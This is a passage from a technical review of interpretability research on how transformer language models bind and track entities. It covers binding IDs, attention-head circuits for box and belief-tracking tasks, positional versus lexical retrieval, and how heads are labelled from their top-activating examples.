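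*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of reversal other than copy suppression. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens on nearly every token and involves both attention and MLP layers. GPT-2 is one of the two families that don't show this pattern, so L10H7's behaviour must have a different source.

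## How heads find what belongs to an entity

In the sentence about Mary and John, the model can find the answer by avoiding the repeated name. That doesn't work for "The apple is in Box C, the cat is in Box D ...", because each object occurs only once. Literal induction would wrongly predict "cat", the word that followed the earlier "the". To predict "apple", the model has to associate the apple with Box C and the cat with Box D, which is called the binding problem.

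### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models mark the members of each pair with a shared tag called a binding ID. In the box example, "apple" and "C" would carry one ID, and "cat" and "D" another. To answer a question about Box C, the model would retrieve the object with the same ID as "C".

They tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives. The hypothesis is that the model simply adds the ID to the vector for each word:

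vector at person k = f_E(person) + b_E(k)

vector at country k = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) form one binding ID, and they don't depend on the particular person or country.

The researchers isolated the difference between two IDs by averaging the vectors for the first and second countries over 500 texts, then subtracting the first average from the second. The countries cancel out, leaving b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracting it from the one at "Thailand" swaps the two IDs without changing the countries. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

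| Change to the vectors | Answers matching the text: first person | Answers matching the text: second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same changes, using random vectors of equal length | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping the IDs on one side reversed nearly every answer. Swapping them on both sides made the original pairs match again.

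When the researchers altered the rotary encoding so that the two people's vectors swapped positions in the text, the answers barely changed, so the IDs aren't just token positions. They could still record order, because every first pair gets the same ID and the model had assigned the IDs before the swap.

IDs also transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt took texts with three people and three countries and replaced the IDs with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with IDs from a task about fruits and 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the original IDs and 31% with random vectors. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model uses a different binding mechanism.

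These experiments changed the residual stream at whole tokens, so they don't identify the heads that write or compare the IDs. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some heads compare the IDs when computing attention scores.

### Four groups of heads in LLaMA 7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced the heads that LLaMA 7B uses to answer the box question. The prompts described seven boxes with one object in each, then asked about one of the boxes. The contents never changed, so the model didn't have to track objects being moved or removed. Each object was mentioned before its box, so the model couldn't answer by finding an earlier "Box C contains the" and copying the next word.

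Using path patching, the researchers worked backwards from the logits and found four groups of heads. In the order in which information flows through them, they are:

| Group | Heads | Where it acts | What it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | First "C" | The clause "The apple is in Box C" | Information about the clause, to the detectors' values |
| Position detectors | 20 | Second "C" | The first "C" | The object's position in the list, to the transmitters' values |
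| Position transmitters | 7 | Final "the" | The second "C" | The same position, to the value fetchers' queries |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Final "the" | "apple" | The object itself, to the logits |

The first two links are V-composition, and the third is Q-composition. The transmitters bring the information "first in the list" to the final token, where it makes the value fetchers attend to the first object.

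The researchers mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and left the MLPs active. The circuit then answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%, and random circuits with the same number of heads at each position scored close to zero.

The circuit has 72 members, counting a head once for each token at which it acts. The published list contains 67 different heads, four of which belong to more than one group. L11H23 is a structure reader at the first "C", a position detector at the second "C" and a position transmitter at the final "the". Its weights are the same at all three tokens, so the labels describe a head's role at a particular token, and one head can have several roles.

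The model also depends on some groups more than others. When the researchers removed the position detectors from the full model, its accuracy fell from 66% to 4%. It fell to 19% without the value fetchers, to 23% without the transmitters, and only to 58% without the structure readers. The circuit on its own scored zero without its value fetchers, while the full model still scored 19%, so the circuit is incomplete and some heads outside it must be able to do part of what the value fetchers do.

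### Position instead of identity

To find out what each group of heads passes on, Prakash and colleagues patched head outputs between prompts with different objects and boxes. In the first prompt of one example, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the query is about Box X. In the second, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C, and the query is about Box C.

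Suppose a researcher copies a head's output from the second prompt into the model's run on the first. The answer should become "computer" if the output carries the object's identity, or "cross", the third object in the first prompt, if it carries the object's position. Another test checked whether the heads carry the box's letter.

The researchers trained a mask to select the heads in each group that together produced each of these results, then checked the selected heads on new prompts. They found that 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried position, and all 40 value fetchers carried the object. The detectors and transmitters therefore pass on where to look, not the word "apple" itself, which the value fetchers read from its own token.

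The structure readers didn't clearly carry any of the three kinds of information. Their name is based only on their attention pattern, so it has much weaker support than the other three names.

The study's main purpose was to find out what fine-tuning changes. It compared LLaMA 7B with three models that started from the same weights: Vicuna, which developers trained further on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, which they trained further on arithmetic. The researchers ran the original circuit in each model without changing the list of heads:

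| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the LLaMA 7B circuit in that model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | 82% | 72% |

Training on arithmetic improved the model's ability to find objects in boxes, and most of that ability still came from the same heads. A from-scratch search for a circuit in Goat, the arithmetic-trained model, found 175 heads in the same four groups. These included all five of the original circuit's structure readers but only 27 of its 40 value fetchers.

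Goat, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, tracks entities more accurately than the original model. To locate the improvement, researchers used activation patching, running both models on the same prompt and copying outputs from one to the other. Copying the outputs of Goat's value fetchers into LLaMA 7B was enough to raise it to Goat's accuracy, and copying those of Goat's transmitters also helped. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism LLaMA 7B already had, and the two models' internal vectors remained similar enough for one to use the other's.

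### Pointers and addresses

The box circuit uses position to find an object, but it doesn't show how the model recognises the right object at the end. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give a general account of this step, which they call a lookback. It has four parts:

- The **reference** is the information that links two places in the text, such as "first in the list".
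- The **address** is a copy of the reference at the earlier token, where the needed information is.
- The **pointer** is another copy, at the later token that needs the information.
- The **payload** is the needed information, stored alongside the address.

The pointer forms the later token's query, and the address forms the earlier token's key. The QK circuit must give the two copies a high score when they share a reference, even if they aren't identical. The head then attends to the earlier token, and its OV circuit moves the payload to the later one.

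In the box example, the final "the" would hold the pointer "first", and "apple" would hold a matching address along with the payload, its own identity. The value fetchers would perform the lookback.

An induction head also matches a query to a key, but it needs only one copy, at "Quill", because the second "Thessaly" supplies the query by itself. In a lookback, the model copies the reference to both tokens, so it can connect tokens that have nothing else in common, like "apple" and "the".

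Prakash and colleagues tested the account by asking models about characters' beliefs, using short stories like this one. Bob fills one container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model should answer "coffee". The researchers propose that it does so with two lookbacks:

1. In the **binding lookback**, the pointer records the order of the character and the container in the question. The matching address is at "coffee", and the payload is the drink's place in the order, "second".
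2. In the **answer lookback**, "second" becomes the pointer. It also leads to "coffee", but this time the payload is the word itself.

The main experiment tested the second lookback in Llama 3 70B. In an alternative story, Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. The researchers patched the vector at the final token of this prompt into the original run, one layer at a time.

After layer 56, the patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the vector contained the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer". The account predicts this answer, even though it is wrong for both prompts, because the patched pointer means "first" and the first drink in the original story is beer. The lookback therefore seems to occur between layers 52 and 56.

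Another experiment changed the addresses instead. Prakash and colleagues swapped the two sentences in the story, so that beer came second, and saved the vectors at both drinks. They then inserted these vectors at the same words in the original story. The words stayed the same, but the vector at "beer" now encoded that the beer belonged to the second character. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model's answer also changed to "beer".

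If the text says that one character can observe the other, the model appears to use a third lookback. Patching only the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the later question and answer worked after layer 31. Between these layers, patching worked only when done in both places. A lookback would explain this, since changing only the pointer or only the address means they no longer match. The researchers are less sure what the payload is in this case.

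The experiments used 80 two-character stories that the model had answered correctly. They patched the residual stream, or a few directions within it, which shows where the pointers and addresses are but not which heads use them. Because each story had only two characters, the experiments also can't show how well a model tells "ninth" from "tenth".

### Information that is present but unused

A token can also contain information about an entity without the model using it to answer questions. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a case of this in Qwen3 32B. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) could read both Bob's trait and Alice's from the tokens about Bob. The two traits lay in largely separate sets of directions, one for the current entity and one for the previous one.

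When the model had to name the tall character, patching Alice's tokens changed the answer, but patching Bob's tokens did not. The model evidently identified Alice through her own tokens and did not use the copy of her trait on Bob's tokens.

The copy does matter when the question is who came after Alice. Patching the next character's tokens changed the answer, and patching the keys had more effect than patching the values. Bogdan and Lindsey interpret this as induction between entities, in which Bob's tokens record that Alice came before him and a question about Alice matches that record.

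This arrangement has limits, which appear in sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where one word belongs to two people in different ways. Given this sentence and a second one with the roles reversed and "drinks" in place of "food", Qwen3 32B scored barely above chance at identifying who prepares what. It did much better when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly in both formats.

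### Three ways to find the same answer

Most of the evidence for retrieval by position comes from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer ones and found that models use two other mechanisms as well. Their example has two prompts. Each lists four people with the food or drink that each one loves, then asks about one of them:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Person in the question |
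|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | Tim |
| Alternative | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | Ann |

The researchers saved the vector at the last token of the alternative prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. They then patched it into the original run. The new answer depends on what the vector uses to find the food:

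| Mechanism | What the patched vector carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second in the list", Ann's place in the alternative prompt | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann", the name in the question | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie", the answer to the alternative prompt | pie |
| None of these | Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because the lexical mechanism can't answer every question, even though a model that already has a pointer to "pie" has in some sense found the answer. For "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", which comes before "tea". Information only moves forward through the text, so the vector at "Tim" can't record that tea comes next. Instead, the model can use "tea" to find a pointer back to "Tim".

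To distinguish this pointer from the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the alternative prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the original prompt. Patching before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to, but patching one layer later did, because the vector then contained the word.

Researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on eight more. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism indicated, so the model seems to track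 position only approximately in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and can pick out a single group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

The positional mechanism points to group p, the lexical one to group l and the reflexive one to group r. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ_p can be larger when p is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights and the width come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

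For Gemma 2 2B on a task about music, the formula's predictions were on average 95% similar to the model's. The score compares two probability distributions, with 100% meaning they are identical, and isn't the share of answers predicted correctly. A rule that always chose the group at position p scored 44%, below the 50% from giving every group the same probability. Much of that rule's failure came from ignoring the blur. Without the other two mechanisms, the bell curve averaged about 76%.

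The balance between the mechanisms also changes with text length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

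### What a "position detector" detects

The heads that Prakash and colleagues called position detectors carry position in the prompts used to test them, but those prompts made other mechanisms hard to detect. Because "apple" comes before "Box C", the vector for "apple" can't record the box's letter, which rules out direct lexical retrieval. In the published examples, the two prompts also share no objects. A reflexive pointer to "computer" would have had no effect in a list without a computer, just as the pointer to "cod" had none. The tests could therefore confirm that a head carried position, but couldn't rule out that it also carried other useful information.

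Reversing the question can change which mechanism matters most. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) includes a box task that names the object and asks for its box. On this task, a 665-million-parameter model with rotary encoding in every layer used the lexical mechanism in 56.6% of cases and the positional one in 17.6%.

Individual heads can also use more than one mechanism. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined nine heads in Llama 3.1 8B that often attended to the correct box when asked where an object was. To find the directions these heads use to match order, they compared queries and keys from pairs with the same order and pairs with different orders:

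ΔC = average of q kᵀ when the order matches − average of q kᵀ when it doesn't

They did the same for the object's identity. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's query and key space, and identity nine or ten. In the heads they present, swapping either the order information or the identity information between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Calling such a head either positional or lexical would therefore leave out one of the two kinds of information it uses. Order and identity together still don't explain the whole attention score.

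These heads read the answer, as LLaMA 7B's value fetchers do, so the result doesn't show that the position detectors carry identity as well as position. None of these later studies tested the LLaMA 7B heads. "Position detector" remains a reasonable label for what those heads do with seven boxes and the object named first, but a reader can't infer from it how much the same heads would contribute in the middle of a list of 20.

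The label may be even less reliable in newer models. Enouen and Galhotra compared the mechanisms in 22 models from eight families, using 29 tasks with 20 groups each. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 models that apply rotary encoding the same way throughout, but the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was more common in all nine models that vary their position encoding between layers. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma 4 2B.

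These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that other researchers had trained identically except for their attention and position encoding. In one design, some layers attend only to nearby tokens and use rotary encoding, while the rest attend to the whole text and have no position encoding. This design roughly halved the ratio of positional retrieval to other kinds. A probe identified an item's place in the list 82.7% of the time instead of 94.8%, but still identified the associated object almost perfectly.

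The same change raised accuracy from 35.0% with rotary encoding throughout to 80.8% with the mixed design when the models had to retrieve several values at once. But accuracy fell from 84.6% to 57.4% when they had to choose one four-word key from others that shared two of its words.

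## How models handle entities whose state changes

Nothing moved in the box examples so far. Suppose instead that a text describes someone putting a peach in Box 1 and a jar in Box 2, then adding a watch to Box 1, removing the jar and moving the peach to Box 2. Box 1 now holds only the watch, though this is never stated. A model could reach this answer by keeping a record of every box and updating it after each sentence. It could also work out the contents of Box 1 from the earlier sentences only when asked.

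### The box task

Much of this research uses a test that Kim and Schuster (2023) built in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Each text describes seven boxes with up to three objects in each, then gives up to 12 operations that put an object in a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains" by naming every object in the box and no others.

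Kim and Schuster wanted a stricter test of entity tracking because an earlier result was weaker than it looked. Other researchers had trained probes to read the contents of beakers from a model's activations after a series of instructions, and the probes were right about 75% of the time. But most of the beakers either hadn't changed or were empty, often because of an instruction to drain them, and that instruction alone is enough to tell that a beaker is empty. Kim and Schuster found that the probes scored 86.8% on these beakers and 3.1% on the rest.

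In tests that involved tracking the contents of boxes, GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial contents, while a version of GPT-3.5 was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Newer models do far better on more natural text. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories in which objects move from place to place. Even Pythia 410M matched human accuracy at choosing where an object ended up, and two models with about 70 billion parameters remained near-perfect on stories where people's accuracy fell to 65%.

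Correct answers don't show how a model produced them. To say where a key is, the model may only need to find the last place the story linked to the key.

### Looking for a running record

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' vector at the last token before the answer, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set of probes to identify which box each object was in, and another to determine only whether each object was in the box being asked about.

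In CodeLlama 13B, for objects mentioned in the text, the probes for the whole world state stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% from guessing. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same contrast.

The 90% is flattering, because most objects in a text aren't in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "no" would usually be right. Tang and colleagues therefore also report how well the probes found the objects that were in the box. They compared the final token with the box numbers in earlier operations, where a model that updates as it reads could store the box's new contents:

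| Token in CodeLlama 13B | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Share of the box's objects that the probes found | Share of the probes' "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The contents of the box are much easier to identify from the final token than from the others, which suggests that the model combines this information only at the end. However, the researchers probed the operations only at the last layer, so they could have missed a record that existed in the middle layers and then faded.

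At the final token, probes recovered the box's earlier contents in about the same layers as its final contents, but less accurately, even though the researchers used only examples that the model had answered correctly. If the model applied the operations in order at that token, with the earliest operation in the lowest layers, probes for the earlier contents should have done best in lower layers than probes for the final contents. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel.

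A probe's score can overstate or understate how well a model tracks changing states. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tested this with stories about people carrying objects between rooms. A linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B located the objects correctly 42.0% of the time, while a more elaborate decoder, which tracked where people were and who held what, reached 98.1%. But the decoder still reached 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which contain nothing about earlier sentences, so the decoder was doing the tracking itself. A low score may mean only that the probe is too simple, so the case that models keep no running record of states also needs experiments that change their activations.

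### Putting an object in a box

To study the "put" operation, Tang and colleagues used texts in which the queried box held one object from the initial description and another that a later sentence had put there. They used path patching to find the circuit of heads in CodeLlama that promoted each object. They sorted the heads in both circuits into four groups, A to D, which correspond to the value fetchers, position transmitters, position detectors and structure readers in LLaMA 7B.

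The two circuits share a fair number of heads in groups A and B, which act at the final token, but few in groups C and D. The heads in group D still seem to serve a similar function in both circuits. When the researchers swapped one group at a time between the circuits, swapping group D preserved the most accuracy.

The circuits also pass on an object's position in the same form. The researchers patched the final token's vector from a text that listed the objects in a different order, then searched for the smallest set of directions that would redirect the answer. The directions they found for described objects worked equally well for objects that a sentence had put in the box, and vice versa. A list of heads traced on descriptions alone would therefore miss other heads that pass on the same kind of information.

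This account covers only the first object in the answer. CodeLlama's first object was correct in 91% of these texts, but it gave the full contents in only 19%. In the rest, it usually named only the described object or only the added one.

### Removing an object everywhere

Removal is harder to trace because a correct answer leaves the object out. Tang and colleagues began by comparing the logits with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but raised the jar's by less, so the jar fell in the ranking. The jar also fell, but by less, when the question was about a different box.

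Probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2". To see which signal the model used, the researchers erased the directions the probes relied on, one token and one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" in the early layers made the model name the jar again. Erasing them at "2" didn't, although the probes had been more accurate there. The model seems to rely on a tag that marks the jar as removed without recording which box it left.

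In the original task this shortcut does no harm, because each kind of object occurs only once. The researchers predicted three situations in which it would fail:

- **Wrong box:** the hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two of a kind:** Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
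- **Put back:** the text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

They tested 300 texts of each kind, then erased the tag wherever the model had wrongly left the object out:

| | CodeLlama 13B: object wrongly left out | CodeLlama 13B: errors fixed by erasing the tag | Llama 3.1 70B: object wrongly left out | Llama 3.1 70B: errors fixed by erasing the tag |
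|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two-pill test is the cleanest. The instruction about the hat is impossible to follow, and a human reader might also assume the writer had confused the boxes.

Llama 3.1 70B almost never left out the peach, so removing an item can't permanently ban its word in that model. The model's 50% repair rate is based on about three errors. In CodeLlama, erasing the tag helped much less with the peach than with the hat or the pill. The researchers attribute this to the model also having to get the order of the two operations right.

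Erasing the tag gives evidence about the mechanism, but it isn't a general fix. The same edit also brings back objects that really are gone, so it helps only if someone already knows that the removal shouldn't apply.

The removal tag has an effect similar to copy suppression, but nobody has found the heads that act on it. Tang and colleagues tried to trace how the tag reaches the answer and report negative results. The model appears to handle moving an object by combining the two other operations, putting a removal tag on the object and adding a new link to the destination box.

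### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied an operation described without naming any objects. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After the items in Boxes R and S are swapped, the model has to say what Box R contains.

If the model updates its whole record at the swap, the record changes as follows:

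before: R → rabbit, S → sock, T → toy

after: R → sock, S → rabbit, T → toy

To answer the question, the model then only has to look up R.

The alternative, which Oh and Demberg call retrieval conditioned rebinding, leaves the original pairs alone. R and "rabbit" keep binding ID 0, S and "sock" keep 1, and T and "toy" keep 2. The model stores the swap as a rule ρ for exchanging IDs:

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

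The question about R starts with ID 0. The rule changes that ID to 1, and the model fetches the object with ID 1, the sock.

Both methods give the right answer, but the information takes a different route in each. In Gemma 2 9B, patching showed that the word "sock" reached the final token directly from its original place in the text, without passing through the mentions of the boxes in the swap. Patching the full stop after the swap affected the answer about the box being asked about, but it didn't transfer new contents for all three boxes, which a complete update should do. These results held with five boxes and an extra swap as a distraction.

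Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the heads involved. They describe five groups, listed here in the order in which information flows:

| Group | Proposed role | Members in Gemma 2 9B after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| E: binding anchor | Writes information about the box's identity at its place in the description | 0 |
| D: swap position transmitter | Reads this information and passes it on through the swap | 1 |
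| C: position updater | Attends to the earlier box position that fits the updated binding | 9 |
| B: dereferencer | Reads the updated binding and directs group A to the right object | 17 |
| A: answer retriever | Attends to "sock" and raises its logit | 11 |

The links from E to D and from C to B use V-composition, while those from D to C and from B to A use Q-composition. Group E is empty because all its heads contributed too little and were pruned. The researchers suggest that the information it would supply may already be in the residual stream.

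When all but these 38 of the model's 672 heads were mean-ablated, the correct object had the highest logit of the three in 89% of cases. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about what guessing would give. However, the correct object's average lead in logits fell from 8.87 in the full model to 2.76 in the circuit.

To find out which group selects the place to read from, the researchers copied attention patterns from other texts into the original run. In one of these texts, the answer was the first object listed instead of the second. Copying only group B's attention pattern at the final colon raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. The control text had different objects but kept the boxes in order, and copying the pattern from it raised the logit of its answer, "egg", by just 0.26. Group B therefore works mainly as a pointer.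 The rise for "rabbit" is stronger evidence of this than the small rise for "egg", because an attention pattern sets only where a head reads, and "egg" is not in the original text.

Similar circuits worked in three other models, but group B didn't match IDs in the same way in all of them. The researchers changed the binding ID in the heads' queries, in their keys, or in both. If a head compares the two, changing either one should redirect its attention, and changing both should cancel out. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the other pair and attention to the original pair:

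| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the changes follow the pattern that matching predicts, and a value of 2.66 means that the ratio grew about fourteenfold. In the Llama models, the keys matter far more than the queries. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern as Gemma 2 9B, but so weakly that the evidence for a contrast between the two families comes mostly from Gemma 2 9B.

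Because the original information stays in place, a model can return to it by mistake. *When Context Changes* (2026) examines cases in which Pythia 160M gives an old value after the text has replaced it. On these errors, head L8H10's attention to the current value was 0.40, compared with 0.75 on correct answers, and head L8H2's was 0.08, compared with 0.57. The heads would write nearly the same output from the current value in both cases, so the difference lay in where they attended. But removing the heads that favoured the current value caused no more of these errors than removing random heads.

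### Labels carried over from an earlier circuit

Oh and Demberg based their five roles on the four groups that Prakash and colleagues described for boxes whose contents never change. They call the roles "an interpretive scaffold" and ran a new search to choose the heads. But the search always ran for five stages and kept a fixed number of heads at each, so it would have produced five groups to name even if the model worked differently.

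Some of the heads don't fit their labels. Three of the nine position updaters, L0H2, L8H13 and L16H10, come before the only remaining swap position transmitter, L17H0, so they can't read its output. L21H7 appears as both a position updater and an answer retriever. The attention experiment directly supports group B's role, while the names of groups D and E depend mainly on where those groups sit in the chain.

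Tang and colleagues also reused the earlier descriptions of groups A to D. They describe group D as sending the object's position, although Prakash and colleagues could not establish what their structure readers carried. Exchanging group D between circuits shows that the two sets of heads can replace each other, but not what information they pass on. Because the later studies started from the earlier descriptions, their matching labels aren't independent evidence that every model uses the same mechanism.

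### Models that learn to track every state

Transformers can learn to keep a running record if their training requires one. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models, mainly Pythia 160M, on sequences of 100 reorderings of three or five objects. The models had to give the new order after each one.

Even these models didn't work through the sequence one step at a time. They appeared to combine neighbouring reorderings in a tree. For four reorderings a, b, c and d:

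one layer: (a b) and (c d)

next layer: (a b)(c d)

Each layer doubles the number of reorderings covered, so a sequence of 100 needs about seven layers. Probes and patching both supported this account, since the length of sequence that the models had resolved grew roughly exponentially with depth. Some models also used a shortcut in which certain early heads attended to reorderings with an odd number of swaps. This let the model compute whether the total number of swaps was odd or even and rule out half of the possible results.

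This differs from what Tang and colleagues found, and the training probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues penalised every wrong intermediate state, whereas ordinary text rarely spells out the state of everything after each event. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B on Python sessions that shuffled five variables and printed some of their values along the way, and they varied how often the values were printed. The model could learn to track simple swaps when the printouts were frequent, but its accuracy fell quickly as they became rarer.

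Siems and colleagues had more success with DeltaNet, a recurrent design that carries a state forward from token to token. It learned the task even with sparse printouts. In the layer they tested, restricting head 3 damaged the tracking, while restricting any other head made no difference.

The wording of the tasks matters too. Tang and colleagues point out that operations in the box task name their objects, so the model can find them later without storing an updated state. The reorderings used by Li and colleagues refer only to positions. The swap of Boxes R and S also names no objects, and it still didn't produce a full update. But a single swap needs only one exchange of IDs. If a second swap exchanged Boxes S and T, the rabbit would end up in Box T, and the model would have to apply both exchanges in the right order to find it. Kim and Schuster also devised an operation that moves the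 contents of one box to another without naming them, which would test in ordinary language whether models store updated states when objects aren't named.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, report a result that better fits the idea that models keep a running record. They replaced a model's activations at the last few items in a history of changes to objects with activations from a different history. The tracked state followed the transplanted activations, so these seem to hold some summary of earlier changes. The result doesn't show whether the summary covers every object or only the one the model needs.

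## How a head gets its name from its top examples

Most of the names so far came from tasks. Researchers chose something a model could do, such as picking between Mary and John, and searched for the heads that helped. But most heads have no known task, so researchers also start with a head, collect the passages on which it is most active, and look for what those passages have in common.

### The choices behind a label

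The procedure has five steps, and the choice at each one can change the name:

1. **Pick a dataset.** Behaviour that is rare in the dataset will probably be rare among the top examples too.
2. **Rank the passages.** Common measures are the head's largest attention weight in the passage, the length of its output vector, and the rise in loss when the researcher ablates the head.
3. **Decide how many passages to read.** A reader might look at only the top ten or also sample from further down the ranking.
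4. **Decide what to display.** This might be lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, or a list of the tokens that send or receive the most attention.
5. **Decide who writes the label.** It can be a researcher or a language model.

The second choice is easy to overlook. The table below shows one invented head attending from the last word to one earlier word in each of three invented passages. The output length is the attention weight times the length of the vector the head would write if all its attention went to that earlier word.

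| Invented passage | Attends to | Attention weight | Vector length at full attention | Output length | Rise in loss without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We packed the stove and the tent" | the second "the" | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.0 |
| "The ferry to Stromness left late. The next ferry to" | "Stromness" | 0.60 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Ask for Ilse. If nobody answers, ring again and ask for" | "Ilse" | 0.45 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

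Ranking the passages by attention weight puts the tent passage first, and a reader might conclude that the head links nouns to their articles. Ranking them by output length puts the ferry passage first, which suggests that the head copies place names. Ranking them by effect on loss puts the Ilse passage first. The loss hardly rises in the ferry passage, and we can suppose this is because other heads also copy "Stromness".

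### HeadVis and Neuronpedia

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, applies this procedure to a whole model. A script runs the model over a dataset and stores each head's attention patterns, along with metrics such as its induction score, its previous-token score and how widely it spreads its attention. The user starts with a scatter plot that has one point per head and can put any metric on either axis. Luger and colleagues suggest starting with heads at the extremes, because these often do something a person can interpret.

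Selecting a head shows its passages, grouped by largest attention weight. Each token's colour shows the largest weight it gives to any one token, and pointing at a token shows where it attends. The user can also recolour the passage by the attention that tokens receive, or see which query and key tokens have the highest average attention. Luger and colleagues' published code sorts passages into ten bands by activation, so a user can also read passages below the top band. The code skips the first position in each text when finding the largest weight, since heads often attend there by default.

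Another view helps check whether a head has several behaviours. It takes the token pairs for which the head's output vector is longest and plots their queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which these vary most. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues treat the plot only as a source of hypotheses, because behaviours can differ in directions it leaves out. The plot selects pairs by output length, while the passage list ranks passages by attention weight, so the plotted pairs may not come from the passages the user has just read.

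Looking at one pair of tokens at a time can also hide a rule about which tokens take priority. For example, a head might attend to one kind of token when the text contains it and to another kind otherwise. Luger and colleagues note that their case studies could not have detected such rules.

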